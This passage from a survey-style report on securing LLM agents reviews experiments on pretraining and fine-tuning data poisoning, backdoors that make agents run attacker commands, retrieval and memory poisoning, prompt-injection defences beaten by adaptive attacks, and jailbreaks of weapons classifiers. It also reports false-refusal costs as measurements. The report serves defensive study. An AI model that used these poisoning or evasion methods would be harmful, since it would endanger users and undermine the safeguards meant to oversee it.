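Kim and colleagues, who examine the design of whole agents, similarly argue that combining language models with ordinary software creates problems that developers can't solve by protecting each component separately. Their case studies of real agents, including AutoGPT, point to gaps in existing defences. The company assistant could therefore have a well-tested email filter and a well-secured document store and still leave attackers a route between them, such as a note that the assistant writes to its own memory.

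Truong-Le and colleagues observe that a tool can behave well during inspection and change after deployment. A digital signature confirms who published a tool and that nobody has altered it since, but a signed tool can still have a malicious description. They suggest that publishers attach evidence of the tool's behaviour, such as the permissions it needs and the results of running it in isolation, and that users be able to withdraw their trust when new evidence appears.

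The other open problems Moia and colleagues list concern the quality of the evidence. Researchers keep finding jailbreaks that get past existing safeguards, and some published attacks are hard to reproduce. Test collections concentrate on malicious prompts, so the reviewers want broader ones that cover privacy attacks, side channels and the software around the model. They also want better ways to find malicious material in very large training sets. Much of the research also appears without peer review.

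### How much the ratings depend on the coders

The line between partial and limited protection is a matter of judgement, because Truong-Le and colleagues set no numerical threshold for a "meaningful" reduction or for "little" remaining success. They also do not report how often their two coders agreed on these ratings. On the simpler question of whether a safeguard was preventive, detective or another type, the coders agreed in 69% of the cases they had in common.

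The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the broad finding is more reliable. If another team upgraded a third of the partial ratings to strong, strong protection would still account for only about a quarter of the assessed links. The count of 382 unevaluated links is also less open to this objection, since coders will usually agree more easily on whether a paper reports a test than on how good the result was.

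### Ordinary controls that few researchers study

Counts of papers can make some security measures look neglected because, like the theft of API keys, they are too familiar to attract many papers. Moia and colleagues list 47 techniques, and for ten of them they cite only guidance from the US Department of Homeland Security, NIST or OWASP. These ten include software updates, strong authentication, vulnerability scanning, secure configuration and encrypted communication.

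When an LLM-integrated system faces the same threat as other software, evidence from other software should count. Strong authentication, for example, makes it harder for a stranger to log in as the purchasing manager, whether the account gives access to a chatbot or a spreadsheet. A company that dismissed every control that hasn't been studied in LLM systems would neglect some of its most dependable protection.

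That evidence doesn't apply to every LLM attack. If the manager has logged in properly and the assistant then follows instructions in a stranger's email, the contract leaks even though authentication worked as intended. Encrypting the email in transit doesn't help either, since the attacker wrote it. For each ordinary control, the company has to check whether the attack depends on the weakness the control removes.

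### Few recovery papers, but not necessarily poor recovery

Companies may be able to recover from attacks on agents even though the count includes only two recovery safeguards. They have long restored backups, cancelled credentials and notified customers after other kinds of attack, but they rarely publish their procedures as research. An incident response plan is among the ten techniques that rest only on guidance.

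The count also depends on how the reviewers define the categories. Truong-Le and colleagues include logging and audit trails in their definition of recovery, but they also give audit logging as an example of detection, so coders could reasonably put the same log in either category. Adding the 14 corrective safeguards to the two for recovery gives 16, which raises the share from 0.4% to 3.5% of the total, still a very small number.

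The shortage matters most where an agent creates problems that an ordinary recovery plan doesn't cover. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that removing a malicious item may leave its effects in memory, retrieval stores, credentials or other agents. They call for research on cleaning up these effects, reconstructing what happened, and measuring how long detection and repair take. The company using the assistant could easily delete a planted price list, but would find it much harder to trace every summary, saved note and message that drew on it. A backup won't help with that unless the company has also logged which documents the assistant retrieved and what it did with them.

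## Experiments on training data, retrieval stores and memory

An employee can delete a false price list that someone has planted in the company's document store. Deleting a planted document doesn't help once a model has learned from it during training, and the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026).

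### Poisoned pretraining data

Developers first train a model on a huge collection of text, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. To plant a backdoor in the model at this stage, an attacker publishes documents in which a chosen trigger always comes just before the unwanted behaviour. The model learns to predict what text comes next, so it learns this pairing. If the trigger is rare, hardly any clean text shows it followed by something else.

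In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested earlier researchers' assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (numerical weights). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which paired a trigger phrase with gibberish.

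The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. The researchers measured how improbable each model's output became after the trigger, on a scale where a rise of 50 means visibly degraded text. The successful backdoors produced rises of more than 200.

The arithmetic shows why this result matters. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. A common rule gives a model about 20 training tokens per parameter. For a model with *N* parameters, the poisoned share is therefore

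$$\frac{250\times1680}{20N}=\frac{21{,}000}{N}$$

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

Souly and colleagues found that the same 250 poisoned documents were enough for both the smallest and the largest model. If the attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, as was previously assumed, the largest model would require almost 22 times as many documents as the smallest. A larger corpus also gives the attacker more places to plant poisoned documents.

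However, gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the researchers measured it before the training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate test, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

### Backdoors that survive later training

After pretraining, developers train a model on curated examples so that it follows instructions, refuses harmful requests and uses tools. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor persists through this later training. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then trained each model to be a command-line agent using only clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

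The more effective trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily appear in an honest user's request. The researchers gave each agent about 1,000 prompts with this trigger and ran each one 32 times. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once on 92.7% of the prompts. The middle-sized agent did so on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. With a rare string of punctuation as the trigger, the largest agent's rate was 10.5%. Models trained without the poison never issued the command.

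The 92.7% measures success over repeated attempts, not the chance that a single request goes wrong. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 8% per attempt would be enough to produce it. Even at that rate, an attacker whose trigger appears in thousands of sessions would succeed many times.

The attack also used many documents, as a 0.1% share is about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with the punctuation trigger, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts, and that result comes from a single training run. The 250 documents that were enough to make a freshly pretrained model produce gibberish may therefore be far too few to produce a harmful action that survives later training.

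In the same study, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests, so those tests wouldn't reveal the backdoor. Documents that stated the malicious rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software fix, worked much better than imitation chat transcripts (92.7% against 3.2% for the largest agent). A filter that looks for planted transcripts would therefore miss the more effective attack.

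### How much planted text reaches the training set

An attacker who posts on the web can't choose which pages a developer will use. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for text planted in public comment sections. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and replaced existing comments in the saved copies with their own text. They then ran the pages through the filters behind an open training set. The chance that planted text survives is a product of three terms:

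$$P(\text{included})=0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 random pages, or about 6,300 if they chose only pages with comments. They would probably need more pages than this, because the simulation didn't include moderators and spam filters, which could remove the comments first.

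The filters discarded most pages, but they discarded poisoned pages hardly more often than pages with their natural comments, which passed 7.2% of the time. Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference because each poisoned comment was on a different page. Text planted in advertisements failed completely because it never appeared in the pages' plain text.

Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of false claims. Rewriting might therefore stop the attack that Souly and colleagues studied but let through the plain prose that worked best for Hu and colleagues.

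Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival. Later instruction training weakened the bias, especially in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters, and less than 15% at 709 million. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of their backdoor. The two behaviours differ, because ordinary training examples may correct a general preference without ever including a backdoor's rare trigger. Both experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so how the leading models would behave is still unknown.

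A provenance record lists each document's source and collection date. If it includes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text changes, a developer can detect that someone has bought an old web domain and replaced its contents. The hash can't detect a document that was malicious from the start. The record also doesn't identify who wrote a comment on a legitimate website, because it names only the website.

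Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need to catch nearly every poisoned document, because an attack needs so few. They consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, which is a service-layer measure.

### Fine-tuning data and the search for backdoors

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, and developers usually control who writes them. An attacker therefore has to, for example, work as a contractor or publish a dataset that the developer adopts, but then needs to poison very few examples. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the training set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the attacker's trigger and almost none that didn't.

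Souly and colleagues found that the success of poisoning during fine-tuning also depends mostly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and adding clean data barely reduced the attack's success. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

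Defenders can look for a backdoor in the finished model by searching for inputs that abruptly change its behaviour or by comparing its internal activity on different inputs. Both are difficult when nobody knows the trigger or the behaviour it sets off, and a trigger as ordinary as a file path would be hard to spot among millions of candidates. Souly and colleagues leave detection to future work. Further training on clean data isn't a dependable repair, since the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived three stages of it. For fine-tuning data, the more promising measures are restricting who can add examples, recording who wrote each one and having a second person review them.

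### Poisoned retrieval stores

To poison a retrieval store, an attacker must write a passage that resembles the expected question closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and that then causes the model to give the wrong answer. In PoisonedRAG, an early attack, Zou and colleagues created this resemblance by putting the target question at the start of each passage. They reported success rates above 90% with five planted passages per question. AgentPoison instead planted entries that an agent retrieves when the user's request contains a trigger.

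*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks against seven defences under the same conditions, with 100 target questions per category of attack and GPT-4o-mini as the default model. The table shows some results on Natural Questions, a standard set of search queries. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of correct answers. The table includes the "AK" version of CorruptRAG, a later attack that presents the false answer as the latest correction.

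| Defence | How it works | PoisonedRAG | AgentPoison | CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% / 27% | 99% / 1% | 88% / 4% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes improbable text | 60% / 27% | 100% / 0% | 89% / 4% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question | 62% / 25% | 48% / 44% | 83% / 4% |
| InstructRAG | Model explains how the documents support its answer | 57% / 39% | 4% / 71% | 62% / 37% |
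| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately, then combines | 31% / 43% | 49% / 40% | 26% / 46% |
| TrustRAG | Removes suspicious clusters of passages and changes how the model answers | 5% / 68% | 2% / 67% | 4% / 70% |

AgentPoison was used here to make the system refuse to answer, which may be why InstructRAG stopped it much more easily than the attacks that supplied a false answer.

The contents of the store mattered as much as most defences. When the researchers added many more passages with the correct answer, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 3% without any defence, and AgentPoison's fell from 99% to 3%. CorruptRAG still succeeded 20% of the time. A company can use this approach for questions that many of its documents answer, but some facts, such as a supplier's new delivery date, may appear in only one email.

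TrustRAG appears to be the best defence, but it can make the system less accurate. In this test, the Phantom attack failed completely even without a defence, and the system answered 99% of the questions correctly. With TrustRAG switched on, that fell to 82%.

### Defences that learned the test

Many filters may have done well because the poisoned text was easy to recognise. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against retrieval poisoning. At least eight used poisoned text that contained the target question word for word, like the text that PoisonedRAG's released code generates. Real documents seldom repeat a user's exact question, so a filter can score well by detecting the repetition. Another five used poisoned text with some other giveaway, such as unusual length or a repeated fragment.

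Kumar and Sahaym then deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's own passages and changed nothing else. The system still retrieved 93% of the passages for their target questions. But RAGuard, a published filter that they rebuilt, missed 76.3% of the passages, up from 19.1% before the deletion.

TrustRAG's first stage could also be evaded. It caught all the poisoned passages in a medical collection, but missed 82.7% of them once the researchers padded them to normal length with shuffled words. They tested only that stage, so the result doesn't directly overturn the low success rates in the table, but those rates may not hold against an attacker who knows about the filter.

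Twelve of the 21 evaluations also did not report a false-positive rate, the share of clean documents that a filter removes at the setting its makers would deploy. Across four collections, TrustRAG's first stage removed 24.4% of clean documents, a loss that users would soon notice.

Removing unpoisoned documents can create new errors. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without a defence. The defences prevented some attacks but also caused the attacker's answer to appear in cases where it hadn't appeared without them. An overall attack success rate hides these cases because the gains and losses partly cancel out. Changing the evaluation criteria could also change which defence ranked first.

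### How outside text gets into memory

An agent's memory differs from a document store because the agent writes much of it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways this happens. The agent may obey an instruction to remember something, or follow a standing rule to save anything relevant. It may condense a long conversation into notes when it runs out of space. Some agents also turn a completed task into a procedure they can reuse.

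The attacker in their experiments couldn't read or edit the memory and could only supply content such as web pages, emails and documents. An attack succeeded if the attacker's instruction, or a paraphrase of it, ended up in memory. Attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, succeeded at an average rate of 50.46%. The agent that wrote and retrieved memories more readily was easier to attack.

Defences against prompt injection gave incomplete protection because some of the planted texts contained no instruction to detect. For example, an email might state that the supplier's invoices now come from a new address. The assistant saves this as a useful fact, and nothing in the wording distinguishes it from a true one. Similarly, *MemPoison* (2026) reports that defences that inspect an entry before saving it work much less well when the attacker spreads the harmful content over several entries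 or makes it depend on a later context.

Some reported attacks are more realistic than others. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses an earlier attack that needed only ordinary queries to the agent. Its inventors reported that over 95% of injections reached memory and over 70% of attacks succeeded on most datasets, but they tested mostly in idealised settings. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises another attack, Zombie Agents, for storing the same text hundreds of times. Simple deduplication would stop Zombie Agents but not an attack that stores a single well-written entry.

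### Stores that must accept outside text

Access control solves an important part of the problem. If only named employees can write to the document store, a stranger can't add a price list without stealing a password or persuading an employee to add it. Keeping a separate memory for each user should prevent one user's entries from affecting another's answers. Companies have long used these controls to protect other databases.

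Restricting who can supply text doesn't help when a system has to accept text from strangers. A purchasing manager looking for new suppliers, for example, needs to receive email from unknown senders. Access control also doesn't stop the attacks that Dash and colleagues tested, because the agent has permission to write to its own memory.

The problem is clearest in "deep research" agents, which read many web pages and write a report with citations. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 3,520 trials in a closed copy of this setting. Their attack introduced an invented criterion for comparing products, without including any instructions, and the agent adopted and researched that criterion. The attacker's product became the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports, while ordinary prompt injection with the same budget almost never worked.

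Software designed to detect injected instructions failed. Asking the agent to verify what it read made the attack less successful but also made the reports less useful. The researchers also tried labelling each claim with its source. This kept the reports useful, but an attacker could defeat it by spreading the invented criterion over several websites, because the labels don't reveal that the same person wrote all of them.

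No measure tested so far reliably separates a stranger's true statements from false ones. A company can limit the harm by checking important facts against a source that outsiders can't write to. For example, it can confirm a supplier's new bank account by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

### Leakage of memorised training data

Models can also repeat passages of their training data word for word, including personal information. An attacker typically gives the model the beginning of a passage and checks whether it continues with the original text. Someone who has downloaded the model's weights can do this as often as they like.

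Deduplicating training data should reduce memorisation, since a model has more chances to memorise a repeated passage. Developers can also filter out personal details before training, but no filter finds them all.

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of unwanted data after a model has been trained. The only exact method is to retrain the model without that data. Methods that need less compute adjust the weights until the model stops repeating the text, but a different prompt may still produce it. Unlearning also requires the developer to know which data to remove, so it is a poor remedy for poisoned data that nobody has noticed.

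### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits leakage during training. It requires that adding or removing one unit of data makes little difference to the model that training is likely to produce. Formally, a randomised training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one unit and any set *S* of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

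A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The term δ (delta) allows for a tiny probability that the limit fails.

Google's VaultGemma Team (2025) trained *VaultGemma*, a model with 1 billion parameters, with software that calculated how each example would change the weights at each step, limited the size of each change and added random noise to the total. The noise hides any single example's contribution but also makes learning harder, so the team used very large batches of about 518,000 examples.

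Their guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. Since *e*² is about 7.4, including one unit in the data can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely. An attacker who initially sees a 50% chance that a certain passage was used can reach at most about 88% confidence by studying the model.

The guarantee applies to one unit, here a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several units, and the team's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. For seven units together, the guarantee weakens to an ε of 14, and *e*¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, which is hardly a limit. A secret that appears in many emails therefore gets little formal protection. The guarantee also does not cover anything the model reads after training, such as the supply contract in the company's document store.

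In theory, the guarantee doesn't protect against the poisoning attack either. The 420,000 poisoned tokens in Souly and colleagues' example would fill at least 410 sequences, far too many for it to give meaningful protection. The noise might still hinder a backdoor in practice, but the VaultGemma Team report no test of this.

Researchers tested memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and comparing its next 50 tokens with the original. They found no exact or near copies, while every earlier Gemma model produced some. This fits the theory, though other prompts might still extract training text.

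The cost in performance was considerable, as these benchmark scores show.

| Benchmark | What it tests | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without differential privacy | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA | Social situations | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

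The team judged the private model roughly comparable to non-private models from five years earlier. Differential privacy may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older training recipe. The largest loss, on TriviaQA, is the easiest to explain, because a model learns an obscure fact from a handful of passages and differential privacy is designed to limit how much it can learn from them.

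An option that takes less compute is to pretrain normally and apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning. This protects a company's fine-tuning data, but the VaultGemma Team warn that it doesn't erase anything the model memorised during pretraining. A supplier could call such a model "private" even though it can still repeat a person's address from the web.

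## Experiments on model training and text filters

Developers cannot keep every malicious sentence out of a model's input, but they can train the model to behave properly when one arrives, or screen the text that enters and leaves the model. Papers that introduce such mitigations often report that almost no attacks succeed against them. The strength of this evidence depends on the attacker, because a fixed list of old attacks is much easier to withstand than a person who knows about the mitigation and keeps trying.

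### Training a model to refuse or to ignore

In safety training, developers show a model harmful requests together with refusals, and then reward the answers that human or automated raters prefer. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests, but no other software enforces the refusals. Training can also cause false refusals, where the model turns down a harmless request. On coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more of the legitimate ones.

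Refusal training does little to stop injected instructions that are harmless in themselves, so developers also train models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above the user and the user above emails, web pages and tool results. Developers give the model examples in which these sources conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranked one.

StruQ, short for "structured queries", puts instructions and data in separate parts of the input. The application marks each part with reserved tokens and deletes those tokens from outside text so that an attacker can't forge them. StruQ also fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data contains an injected instruction and the answer ignores it. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to the same input, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injected instruction. The training makes the first answer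 more probable and the second less probable.

All three methods aim for the separation that Zverev and colleagues defined. They add no overhead to each request after training. But the separation is only learned behavior, and an attacker can look for text that breaks it.

### Screening the text

A classifier scores a piece of text, and the application blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but causes more false refusals. An application can use an input classifier to check the text sent to the model or an output classifier to check the model's response.

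Prompt injection detectors are classifiers that look for instructions in emails, documents and tool results. PromptGuard, PIGuard and the Protect AI detector are small models that can run before every request. Two other designs rely on information the attacker supposedly lacks. Data Sentinel has a detector model repeat a secret key while reading the suspect text, and treats failure as a sign that the text diverted the model. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, the calls probably came from the retrieved text. The second run adds computation and delay.

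The measures that are easiest to apply only add text to the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Three add text to the prompt, three train the model, four are detectors and two rely on secrets. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

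The researchers used an automated search in which one language model proposed an attack, they ran it against the defended system, and another model scored how close it came to succeeding. The search kept the promising attempts and generated variations on them, for up to 800 queries. For some defences, they instead trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for getting nearer to its goal. They also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and over 500 human participants.

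The table shows their results for agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 80 attack cases from AgentDojo. The static attack is the benchmark's standard text.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
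| Model Armor (Google's detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

The search beat MELON and PIGuard in most cases, even though both have perfect scores in the static column. On this model, it needed a median of only 20 queries against MELON and 46 against PIGuard.

Defenses that train the model did no better. AgentDojo's static attacks originally had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model. In the retest, static attacks succeeded 5% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. The rates for Llama 3.3, the model from which SecAlign was made, were 35% and 100%, so the training greatly reduced the success of known attacks but had almost no effect on the success of attacks that people write themselves. It did raise the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37.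 StruQ and Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed in every case tested.

Static tests can easily mislead, as the results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show. With no added defence, the standard attack never succeeded, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. A useless filter tested on this model with only the standard attack would therefore get a perfect score.

GPT-5 Mini was also the most resistant to the search. Its adaptive attack success rate fell to 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would defeat these combinations too, which is plausible, but they didn't demonstrate it. They also report high variance between runs of the search, so the gap between 75% and 47% may partly be due to chance.

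The search used each detector's confidence score, which a stranger who emails the purchasing manager would not see. However, an attacker can often rehearse by downloading the same detector or opening an account with the same provider. The search is a less realistic test for a company whose combination of model, prompt and filter is private.

Human participants and an automated search both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. Each scenario was beaten by at least one participant, while the search beat 69% of them. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program, so it doesn't show that people are better attackers. But a defence that withstands an automated attack can still fail against people.

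### The cost in ordinary work

The "tasks completed" column matters as much as the others to a company that wants to use its assistant. With PIGuard or Protect AI, the Gemini agent completed 39% of ordinary tasks instead of 74%. PIGuard has the lowest adaptive rate in the table, but some of that resistance may come from blocking so much. PromptGuard lowered task completion by only two percentage points but stopped very little.

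Filters can interfere more with users' tasks during an attack, because a detector that discards a flagged email also discards the delivery date in it. In an experiment described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), PromptGuard blocked one type of attack well, but the agent it protected finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time. A supplier's rival could exploit this by adding suspicious wording to messages so that the detector discards them.

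Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defense, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. Their results don't support using a detector as the main protection for an agent that can send confidential files.

### Training on more attacks

Developers commonly respond to such failures by collecting successful attacks and training the model on them. The study that Help Net Security describes, from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH, tested whether a larger collection gives a better defence. Two automated tools found 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks on the same small model, Qwen3-4B. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then attacked both versions with three methods that were not used in the training. At worst, attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on the larger collection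 and in 11 against the version trained on the smaller one.

The test was small, with only forty tasks, and the researchers had picked them because simple attacks already worked on them. But the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. They attribute it to attack tools, which tend to find one trick and reword it thousands of times, so the model learns to resist the wording but stays vulnerable to other tricks.

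They then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques, and trained the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the resulting agents. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the weak spots. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% against 61.86%), so this method avoided the drop in task completion that detectors cause.

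OpenAI trains on a far larger scale. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that learns through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve against each other. OpenAI introduced it partly because its latest models had already reached the top of common robustness tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of those in OpenAI's indirect tests. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to harden its models, so a low failure rate against it may partly reflect adaptation to that particular attacker.

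### Classifiers for questions about weapons

The strongest evidence for text filters concerns a narrower problem, stopping users from extracting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* take their name from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that a model uses this list to generate many example conversations, and that developers train one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut the answer off partway through.

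That version refused 0.38% of real users' queries and added 23% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could still get past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by getting the model to answer in coded language that made sense only when read with the question. Such tricks make the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. The difference suggests that attackers might find other tricks that reduce its capability less.

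Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It worked better but cost half as much again to run. To reduce the cost, they put a much cheaper check in front of it. This check, called a linear probe, uses numbers that the protected model has already computed while writing. If $a_t$ stands for the model's internal activations at token $t$, the probe's score is

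$$z_t=w\cdot a_t+b$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned from examples. The system averages the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger a refusal. About 5.5% of exchanges score high enough to go to the full classifier, and the final decision combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining the probe with the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Two filters that both read the text from outside the model agreed more closely with each other, and combining them helped less.

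To test each version, Anthropic paid people to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. It counted a strategy as a "high-risk" break if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Computing cost, relative to the older system | Users' queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
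| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings are impressive. A refusal rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000. Some of those queries may have been real attempts to get weapons information, so false refusals may be even rarer. Unlike most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, this one faced paid human attackers for an estimated 1,736 hours before publication.

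The ranking by robustness is less certain than it looks in the table because there were so few breaks. The final system may be the most robust of the four, but it had only one break in 198,000 attempts. At the rate of the two-classifier cascade in the third row, that many attempts would produce 1.7 breaks on average, with about a 48% chance of one or none. Even at the older system's rate, that chance would be about 12%.

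The bounty also didn't attract every capable attacker. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the cascade in the third row, but they report none for the final version. All these tests are Anthropic's own, and they cover only weapons topics.

Classifiers are unlikely to work as well against prompt injection. A classifier can learn to recognise a recipe for a nerve agent because the recipe is dangerous whoever asks for it. Chang and colleagues argued that nobody can recognise an injected instruction without knowing the user's task. For example, a request to email a document may be an attack or part of that task.

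### Injection results from model developers

Developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and the scores have improved quickly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which includes results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 2.0% against Opus 5, 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

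That last figure is very different from the 0.05% and 3.77% that OpenAI reported for the same model. The two companies used different attacks and counted differently, since one gave the attacker 15 chances and the other averaged single attempts. Both sets of figures can be accurate, but a buyer would learn almost nothing by comparing Anthropic's headline number with OpenAI's.

Results also vary with the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. A later VentureBeat article reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding succeeded on 7.03% of attempts, or 2.09% with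 safeguards. Opus 4.8's higher coding rate may only reflect a stronger attacker.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent encounters, zero failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. The real uncertainty is larger because the scenarios are not a random sample of future attacks.

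*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites OpenAI's October figures of 99.99% resistance to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones. In OpenAI's own tests, the model is still less resistant to indirect injection, the kind that threatens the company assistant.

### Tests by outsiders

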